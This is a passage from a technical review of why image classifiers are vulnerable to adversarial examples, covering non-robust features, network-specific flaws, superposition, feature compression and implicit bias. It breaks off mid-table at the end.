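Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization on photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and on images from ten AI generators. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its principal directions and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). This took at least 30,000 images per class, most of them flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. At such values, the bounded-density theorem's lower bound on the probability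 of adversarial examples is negative.

That invalidates the proof of inevitability but isn't evidence of safety. Two classes that both fill a cube with sides of 0.45 also have a λ of 0.80, yet they are easier to attack than classes that fill the unit cube because all distances are smaller. For the whole seed dataset, λ rose from 0.43 to 2.31, so much of the localization is common to all the classes. The separation between classes matters more, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to assess for real images.

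### More pixels, weaker networks

The same group tested the effect of dimension directly. They shrank high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained networks of four designs at each size, with and without defences. They measured the mean squared change per value needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time. As image size increased, this measure for the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on the food photographs, 15-fold on the seeds and over 20-fold on the generated images.

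On the food photographs, the typical change per value fell from about 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9 as the images grew. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation still rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Concentration in the unit cube alone would have kept the total length roughly constant. Making the network choose a particular wrong class took 3.6 times as much mean squared change as causing any misclassification at the smallest size, and 2.6 times as much at the largest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had proved for bounded densities that the extra change needed to reach a particular class vanishes as dimension grows.

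They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks. One construction suggests that geometry doesn't make it inevitable. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to the 64 × 64 network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier would take at least as large a mean squared change as fooling the small network. On the food photographs, fooling the small network took over three times the mean squared change that fooled the most robust network trained at 256 × 256. The larger images therefore allow a more robust classifier than the networks trained on them, although it would have the small network's clean accuracy, which was typically lower.

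## Predictive but non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of the vulnerability comes from the data rather than from flaws in the network, such as a tilted boundary or a leftover random weight. In their view, photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the class, even in new photographs. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns, and an attacker can alter them with a tiny change.

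### Useful features and robust features

The definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation of every input:

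E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even at γ = 0, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a formula for how much an attack weakens a linear feature. Let f(x) = a·x/s, where a has length 1 and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. An attacker who can change x by at most ε in ℓ2 norm can reduce the feature's correlation with the label y from E[y·f(x)] to E[y·f(x)] − ε/s. Suppose two features both have a correlation of 0.4 and ε is 0.5. If s = 2 for the first feature, its correlation under attack is 0.15, so it is robust. If s = 0.1 for the second, its correlation falls to −4.6, so it is not. Standard training rewards only the correlation on unaltered data, so it treats the two features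 the same.

Goh looked for predictive but non-robust features among the principal directions of the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10. No single direction was both clearly useful and clearly non-robust, because the less robust directions were also less predictive. Adding up many of the weak directions produced a feature that was both useful and non-robust.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network

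Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by trying to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained network and recorded its activations in the last layer before the class scores. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and used 1,000 steps of gradient descent to change its pixels so that it produced nearly the same activations as x. They then gave the changed image the label of x. Because the starting image was random, any features left over from it should be unrelated to that label, and only the features that the robust network uses should still predict the class.

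They used standard training to fit a new network to these rebuilt images and tested it on the ordinary test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard network. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
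| Rebuilt from the robust network | Standard | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt from the standard network | Standard | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images therefore gave a standard network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training. Stronger attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered its robust accuracy by at most two percentage points. Part of the shortfall relative to adversarial training comes from the mismatch between rebuilt and real images. For perturbations of size 0.25, robust accuracy was about 62% on rebuilt versions of the test images and 48% on the originals.

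### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image x, chose a target class t, and perturbed x by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm until a standard network classified it as t. They then labelled the perturbed image t and trained a new network on the relabelled set. A perturbed picture of a dog, for example, still looks like a dog to a person but is now labelled "cat".

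They chose the target in two ways. Under random relabelling, t is a random class for each image. Under fixed relabelling, t depends on the true class, so that every image of class 1 gets the label 2, every image of class 2 gets the label 3, and so on. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, using perturbations of length 3. The new networks had these accuracies, in per cent, on ordinary test images with correct labels:

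| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random relabelling | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed relabelling, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

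### How a perturbation can teach

Surprisingly, a network can learn to recognize cats from images of other things with small adversarial perturbations added. *Theoretical understanding of learning from adversarial perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) examines how this is possible. The effect appears even in a linear classifier, where the algebra takes only a few lines.

Take two equally common classes and measure inputs from their overall average. The simplest linear classifier has as its weight vector w the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, which is the direction of the first gradient step from zero weights. Let m be the length of w, which is half the distance between the class averages, and let u = w/m. The best ℓ2 attack towards the label tᵢ adds ε·tᵢ·u to the image. A new classifier that learns in the same way from the relabelled images has weights

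w′ = average of tᵢ(xᵢ + ε·tᵢ·u) = (average of tᵢxᵢ) + ε·u,

because tᵢ² = 1. The images contribute the first term and the perturbations the second.

If the labels are random, the images mostly cancel out. The average of 50,000 images of length 16 has a length of about 0.07, while the perturbations contribute 0.5. The new classifier therefore points in almost the same direction as the old one. Each perturbation is a faint copy of what the first classifier learned and, unlike the visible content, always matches its label.

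If the relabelling is fixed, then tᵢ = −yᵢ and the first term is −m·u, so the weights are w′ = (ε − m)·u. They point in the correct direction, u, only if ε > m. This is also the condition for the feature u·x to be non-robust, because its average agreement with the label is m and an attacker can reduce that by ε. Under random relabelling, the new classifier would learn from this feature whether or not it is robust.

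Fixed relabelling is the better test because, with random labels, the attack can shift robust features slightly towards the new label, and a network can learn from that shift. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh measured this effect using only the ten features of a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on these features reached 23.5% test accuracy with random relabelling but 6.81%, worse than guessing, with fixed relabelling. The 23.5% figure is a lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might leak more. Goh compares it with a total accuracy of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Leakage could therefore explain a good part of the result for random relabelling.

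With fixed relabelling, a network that relied on robust features would learn the shifted labels and classify a test image of class 1 as class 2. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained matched the true labels on 43.7% of test images and the shifted labels on 16.2%. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Small perturbations made with a standard network evidently contain enough predictive features to override the visible content, while those made with an adversarially trained network contain few that can compete with it.

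The same test answers an objection Goh raised to the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a useless pattern that an attacker can easily change also produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from the robust part. An attack on this mixture would change only the useless part, and the robust part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained with fixed relabelling would learn the wrong labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that the definition allows such mixtures but argued that the experiment rules them out as the explanation. Neither they nor Goh had a definition that excludes such mixtures.

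### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model they could solve exactly. Inputs with label y come from a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ and covariance matrix Σ. Fitting μ and Σ by maximum likelihood gives a linear classifier with weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates are independent, each weight is that coordinate's mean divided by its variance.

Suppose the first coordinate has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is the better predictor, because its means lie two standard deviations from zero instead of one. The classifier gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 40 and is right 98.7% of the time. But an input at the centre of its class has a score of 5, which falls to zero after a shift of only 0.125, almost all of it in the second coordinate.

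That shift is large in the second coordinate's standard deviations (2.5), but its ℓ2 length is small compared with the distance of 2.01 between the class centres. The classifier in this model is vulnerable because it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the data vary along it, whereas the threat model uses ℓ2 distance, which treats all directions alike.

For an attacker who pays a price C for the size of the perturbation, Ilyas and colleagues proved that the attack raises the loss by the sum, over all principal directions, of

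(C·vᵢ / (C·vᵢ − 1))² − 1,

where vᵢ is the variance along direction i. With C = 4, two directions of variance 1 contribute about 1.6 in total. Variances of 1.7 and 0.3 have the same sum but contribute about 35, nearly all of it from the narrower direction. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, so that the two measures agree.

Adversarial training changes the covariance that the classifier learns but not the mean. For small attacks, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, the learned covariance is

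Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. If 1/λ is 0.1 in the example, the learned variance of the second coordinate rises from 0.0025 to 0.117, and the weights become about 0.84 and 0.85. Moving a class centre to the boundary now takes a shift of 0.77 instead of 0.125. The angle between the weights and the line joining the class centres falls from 83° to 40°. Accuracy falls too, to about 86%, because the classifier has nearly given up its best predictor. Robustness doesn't have to cost accuracy in this way, and Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar dataset on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but standard training misses it.

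The non-robust features explanation is geometrically very similar to boundary tilting, since both involve large weights on directions in which the data barely vary. Tanay and Griffin attributed those weights to overfitting, but in the non-robust features explanation they are correct and improve accuracy on new data. The relabelling experiments support the latter explanation for at least part of the vulnerability, because a tilt that only fitted noise in the training images would not help a second network classify new ones.

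### Transfer

If the patterns belong to the data, networks trained on different samples of the same kind of image can all learn them, and a perturbation that alters the patterns will fool all the networks. This would account for the transfer of adversarial examples between Szegedy and colleagues' two MNIST networks, which is hard to explain by random starting weights or overfitting.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation by training five network designs on images perturbed against a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and relabelled by a fixed rule. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. Five designs is a small sample, and any resemblance to the ResNet-50 could raise both measures. The pattern also held at the other extreme, where Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are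 Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

### Features or imitation?

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace argued that the relabelling results are a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 63.1% test accuracy, kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. The images were unperturbed, so a network can learn a lot from another network's mistakes alone.

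Engstrom and colleagues replied that this kind of imitation passes on features, as they had claimed. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green, and a new network trained on that mistake could learn to associate green with frogs. The new network would do badly on test images if the features it learned did not predict the class.

The reply is convincing for fixed relabelling, because the new label depends only on the true class and the old network can influence the new one only through the perturbation. But Wallace also gave an example in which the old network had learned nothing general and had only memorised random labels for 32 random points. A network trained on its adversarial examples still recovered 23 of the 32 labels. Adversarial perturbations can therefore pass on whatever a network has learned, including noise. The new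 network's accuracy on new images, rather than its imitation of the old one, shows that some of what the perturbations carry on CIFAR-10 is a real pattern in the data.

### Are the features useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed a stricter standard, under which a feature counts as useful only if several kinds of training can use it. They tested ordinary training with labels and three self-supervised methods, which learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove noise. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of two datasets, fitted a linear classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original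 images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with ordinary training but only 0.074 with contrastive learning and 0.141 with diffusion. Robust features scored at least 0.672 with every method. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

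The comparison somewhat favoured the robust features, because Li and colleagues limited the changes that added non-robust features to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 but put no limit on those that added robust features. This made the non-robust signal much fainter. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they took non-robust features from a contrastive network, contrastive learning reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with them, while ordinary training reached only 18.71%. This gap suggests that each method has its own non-robust features.

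These results are consistent with the original definition, which requires only a correlation with the label. But they weaken the explanation of transfer, because networks trained on the same images can learn different non-robust features if their objectives differ.

### The robust dataset under stronger attacks

The claim that training images determine a network's robustness has held up less well. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 using an adversarially trained network, trained a model on the new images and tested it with ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the 2019 tests used small ℓ2 attacks. The table shows their results in per cent.

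| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 3/255 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |
| Standard training on robust dataset | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
| Standard training on non-robust dataset | 81.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

At the usual benchmark size of 8/255, the robust dataset gave no more protection than the non-robust one. This doesn't overturn the 2019 result, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the largest attack in the original tests. At 3/255, where the length is at most 0.65, the robust dataset still helped a great deal. Using AutoAttack at an ℓ2 size of 0.5, Li and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 18.9%, close to the original 21.85%, but it was only 8.24% when they trained the network without random flips and crops of the images. The dataset alone therefore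 doesn't determine robustness, even to small attacks, and Engstrom and colleagues had said in 2019 that they did not attribute adversarial examples purely to the dataset.

Crawford and colleagues tested whether the protection disappears because networks trained on the robust dataset have individual flaws unrelated to any pattern in the data. They tried each adversarial example on four more networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights. At 8/255, only about 10% of the successful examples left the other four networks' predictions nearly unchanged. Most of the attacks therefore exploited something that all the networks had learned, which suggests that non-robust features had come back.

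They then rebuilt the dataset again, using the network trained on the robust dataset. The new images looked like their random starting images rather than the images whose activations they matched, as also happens when the source is a standard network. Crawford and colleagues explain this by drawing on earlier work, including *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), according to which robust features can consist of many useful non-robust ones. An image that contains the robust feature then also contains its non-robust parts, and a network can learn those parts separately under standard training.

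## Network-specific flaws, superposition and the number of causes

Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary attacks alter patterns that help classify new photographs. Nakkiran showed that networks also have weaknesses unrelated to such patterns, by designing attacks to fool one network but not others.

### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran trained a network f on CIFAR-10 and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. At each step, the attack changes the image x to lower the sum

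L(f(x), t) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x), y),

where t is the target class, y the correct label and f₁ to f₁₀ the other networks. The first term pulls f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Suppose the target is "airplane" and a step makes a picture of a dog bluer, because airplanes usually appear against blue sky. That step would move all eleven networks, so the second term opposes it. The attack is left with changes that work on f alone.

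At ℓ∞ size 8/255, the attack succeeded against f on 98.6% of images, but a newly trained network predicted the target class on only 0.8%. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded on 99.6% and transferred on 52.1%. Nakkiran then relabelled the non-transferring examples by a fixed rule and trained a new network on them. On ordinary test images, its predictions matched the true labels 2.5% of the time and the labels the rule would assign 75.9% of the time, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the perturbations. When the training examples came from ordinary projected gradient descent, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

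Nakkiran also built a task to show that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Every image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a convolutional network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then made it fail on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. According to Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, fitting noisy labels can force a network to be steep somewhere, and here it was steep near the test images.

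Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that fixing flaws in models won't be enough while networks still rely on non-robust features.

### How often ordinary attacks exploit flaws

Nakkiran's examples needed a specially designed attack. Crawford and colleagues asked how often an ordinary attack exploits the same kind of flaw. As in their test of the robust dataset, they trained four more networks for each one they attacked. They averaged the four networks' output probabilities, measured how far the average moved between the original image and the perturbed one, and divided this distance by the typical distance between real images of the two classes.

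A score of 1 means the other networks respond as if a real cat had replaced a real dog. A score near 0 means they barely respond, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug. The table shows the percentage of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that score below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation, one of the three training methods, trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly.

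| ℓ∞ size | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

The weakest attacks on a standard network mostly exploit bugs, while attacks of the usual benchmark size almost never do. The bugs still exist at 8/255, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Nakkiran's attack also found non-transferring examples for nearly every image at that size. The percentages therefore describe which weakness an ordinary attack uses when both are available. Crawford and colleagues suggest that gradients lead mainly to predictive features because those features influence the loss most during training.

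For the adversarially trained network, over a third of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs, affecting roughly a tenth of all test images. A fair part of the vulnerability that remains after adversarial training may therefore be specific to the individual network.

Bugs are also easy to undo with random changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues made non-transferring examples with Nakkiran's method at 16/255, then applied the same kinds of random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that the networks had been trained with. The attacked network returned to the original label on 85.7% of these examples, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. The loss has a sharp minimum around a bug, but around a feature-based example it is about as flat as around a natural image.

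This led Crawford and colleagues to test sharpness-aware minimisation. At 1/255 it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs by more than half, but it didn't make the features more robust. When they computed perturbations from the other four networks only, the shortest ones that fooled the attacked network had an average ℓ2 length of 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, and 1.61 with adversarial training. That the method reduced one weakness but not the other is good evidence that the two are distinct, though they expect real examples to lie on a continuum between them.

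The score can count a flaw as a feature because all five networks share a design and a training set. If they all overfitted the same mislabelled images in the same way, the resulting flaw would transfer between them. The relabelling experiments are a stricter test because the pattern must work on new images.

### Superposition and interference

The non-robust features account doesn't specify what inside a network makes a useful pattern easy to alter. One proposal is that networks store too many features in too little space. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often write a layer's activations h as

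h = a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k,

where each vᵢ is a direction of length 1 that stands for one feature and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A "feature" here is a property that the network represents by a direction, such as the presence of fur. Ilyas and colleagues used the word more broadly, for any function of the input.

A layer with m units can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If the network stores more than m features in that layer, some of their directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

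The price is interference. Reading feature j from the layer gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

On natural inputs most of the aᵢ are zero, so the sum is small, but an attacker can activate many features at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the target's reading, as much as if the target were fully present. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument with weights in place of overlaps. The altered features don't need to have anything in common except their overlap with the target, which would explain why perturbations look like noise to people.

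The effect in this example is smaller if the attacker has a limited ℓ2 budget, because a hundred changes of 0.1 have a combined length of 1, the same as raising the target directly by 1. For k directions spread evenly over m dimensions, the best perturbation of length 1 changes a feature's reading by √(k/m), compared with 1 if there were no overlap. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is only about 2.2. Superposition could therefore explain invisible perturbations only if the crowding were severe or the effect built up over many layers. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the effect builds up, because errors in one layer become inputs to the next.

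### Evidence from small networks

Gorton and Lewis extended an experiment by Elhage and colleagues that had linked superposition to vulnerability. Their networks are trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network stores. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed pairs whose two members pointed in opposite directions.

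Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so this experiment alone doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore also tested the reverse by training new networks on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs with the same sparsity. This adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and superposition. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the robust network had about half the average overlap of the other. Many robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

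In Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, each input lists pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers and then scores the classes. The correct class can be recalculated after any perturbation, so an attack counts as successful only if the prediction changes and the correct class doesn't. The best ℓ2 perturbation from class s towards class t points in the direction

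Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_s and w_t are the weights that score the two classes.

The perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this direction. Their average cosine similarity to it (1 for identical directions, about 0 for random ones) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the score difference, which the attack follows whether or not the classes overlap. A better test was to set m equal to k, which leaves room for every class to have its own perpendicular direction. The networks learned such directions, and 1,000 attacks found no adversarial examples.

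Stevinson and colleagues also tested whether perturbations transfer between networks, which should happen when the networks arrange their features in the same way. They controlled the arrangement through correlations in the data. When the evidence for each class appeared independently, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. This could explain why Szegedy and colleagues' two MNIST networks shared weaknesses, since both halves of the dataset have much the same correlations.

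### Superposition in image classifiers

In ordinary networks, researchers don't know the full list of features and can't measure superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned directions. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could rebuild its activations with a given number of active directions, which they took as a sign of less superposition. The result could also be explained by robust networks discarding more information about the image, though Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation. Discarding information would make the activations simpler and easier to rebuild even if no directions overlapped.

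They also found that projected gradient descent raised the average number of active directions in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. This is consistent with an attack that works by changing many features slightly at once. But they could not change superposition in an ordinary network to test whether its robustness would change as a result.

Stevinson and colleagues came closer by inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, a common type of image network. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score, then checked whether overlaps between the class directions predicted those pushes, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of 2 units but only 0.16 with 10 units, one for each class. The narrowest layer also cut clean accuracy from 89.3% to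 58.7%.

Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 when the penalty on large weights was weak and 0.79 when it was strong. The strong penalty had reduced the activations to about 6 dimensions, compared with 29 under the weak one. Overlap between classes therefore predicts little about attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, even though standard networks have almost no robust accuracy. Features in earlier layers may overlap much more, but testing that requires a reliable way to identify them. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

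### Feature compression

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares a network with the most robust classifier possible. In its main example, the input is x = Az, where A is a d × d matrix of random Gaussian numbers and z is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. Each of the 2^d possible inputs is therefore a sum of the columns of A with plus or minus signs. The label is the last entry of z, which is the sign given to the last column in that sum.

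They prove that, with high probability, inputs with different labels are at least α√d apart, for some constant α. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest known input can therefore withstand perturbations whose length grows as √d. They then consider a linear network of any depth that outputs +1 or −1 on every input. Its output can't depend on the signs of the first d − 1 columns, so it must depend only on the component of x along the one direction perpendicular to all of them.

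The last column has length about √d, but its component along that direction is a single Gaussian number, typically smaller than 1. An attacker can reverse the output by moving x by twice that component, however large d is. The network's robustness is therefore about 1/√d of the best possible. For d = 3,072, that is about 1/55, times a constant not given in the theorem.

Much of the fragility in the theorem comes from requiring exact outputs. A linear classifier that measured x along the last column itself would be right about 84% of the time, and its decision boundary would typically lie at a distance of order √d. The theorem thus shows how fragile a linear function becomes when it must fit all of this data exactly, whereas real networks are nonlinear and their outputs are not exact.

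Gao and colleagues trained 50 linear networks at d = 12, and 20 of them classified every input correctly. Eighteen of those had learned nearly the predicted direction. Their robustness averaged 0.36 of the best possible, close to the predicted 0.33.

For nonlinear networks, they compare two routes out of a class. Moving straight towards the nearest input of another class changes the score difference at a rate equal to the length of the gradient times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the route. Following the gradient changes it at a rate equal to the gradient's full length. If the gradient has a similar length everywhere and cos θ is small, an attacker who follows the gradient therefore has a much shorter route. The argument doesn't establish that cos θ is small in trained networks, and a related theorem gets a small value by treating the gradients as random vectors. Cos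 θ also appears in boundary tilting, which Tanay and Griffin attributed to overfitting. Here the network fits every input that exists, so overfitting can't be the cause.

The name comes from an earlier hypothesis, in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), that fragility follows from compression itself, such as reducing the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to ten class scores. But compression alone can't be enough, because the linear classifier for black and white squares reduces 3,072 values to one number and is very robust. Robustness depends on which direction the classifier keeps. A shorter version of the theorem by the same group has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

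### One phenomenon or several?

Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary explanation, while Crawford and colleagues argue for at least two separate weaknesses. Three artificial tasks support the view that there are several causes, because each produces adversarial examples without the causes at work in the other two. Nakkiran's squares involve only two classes and one obvious pattern, and the network becomes fragile by fitting wrong labels. Stevinson and colleagues' task has no wrong labels, and the network stops being fragile when it has enough dimensions. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the labels are correct, the training set contains every possible input, and the network has 3,000 hidden units for 12 input values, so neither overfitting nor a shortage of dimensions can explain the adversarial examples.

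This doesn't settle how much each cause contributes on photographs, where several explanations may describe the same perturbation. The direction that Gao and colleagues' network measures predicts the label perfectly and is easy to alter, so it meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Gao and colleagues object that it is only a fragment of a robust pattern (the whole last column), and that removing it from the data would harm a robust classifier too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports a similar finding in trained networks: their non-robust features respond mostly to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can recognise.

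Superposition could also be how a network stores non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them. On this view, the data determine which patterns are useful and how they are correlated, while the network's limited number of dimensions determines which of them an attacker can easily exploit.

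Testing whether adversarial examples transfer between networks isn't enough to separate these causes. Examples that don't transfer can come from overfitting, but they also appeared in Stevinson and colleagues' networks when the features were uncorrelated, because each network had its own pattern of overlaps between features. Removing label noise or stopping training early should help if the cause is overfitting but do little if it is overlap, while adding dimensions should help with overlap. When examples do transfer, relabelling them and training a second network on them can show whether the perturbations carry predictive patterns, but not how the first network stored those patterns.

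The most direct test of superposition would be to widen a network while keeping its data and accuracy the same. Von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks had decision boundaries further from the inputs, but we would also expect this from the law of robustness, so the result doesn't favour superposition over that explanation.

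## Implicit bias and simplicity bias of gradient training

A large network can fit its training data with many parameter settings, some far more robust than others. Standard training doesn't reward the robust ones, but it tends to reach some of these settings rather than others, a tendency called implicit bias. Theorists often use implicit bias to explain why networks do well on new data. Since 2022, several have proved that on certain datasets the same bias leads to a fragile network even though a robust one exists.

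### A large margin in parameter space

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) described this preference in homogeneous networks, a broad class in which multiplying all the parameters by any c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, and so are two-layer ReLU networks with biases in the first layer only. Scaling the parameters by c never changes the output's sign, so only the direction of the parameter vector θ matters for classification.

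Lyu and Li studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assumed logistic loss or a similar loss, and a network that at some point classifies every training example correctly. From then on the parameters keep growing, and any direction they settle towards satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

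where f is the network's output and each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. An optimum normally satisfies the KKT conditions, but other points can satisfy them too.

The smallest parameters that give a margin of 1 also give the largest margin of any parameters that size. For a linear classifier, this solution is also the most robust one in ℓ2, because the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. With a hidden layer, the solution with the smallest parameters may not be the most robust. Small parameters limit how steep the network can be, but a network with larger parameters may be flatter near the data.

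*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example with d training inputs, half in each class. Each input has one nonzero entry, of size √d, in a different position from the others. The first two networks in the table come from the paper, and the third is a simpler one that fits the same data. All three output exactly +1 or −1 on the training inputs. The figures in the table are for d = 3,072.

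| Network | Smallest ‖θ‖² that gives these outputs | ℓ2 change that brings the output to zero |
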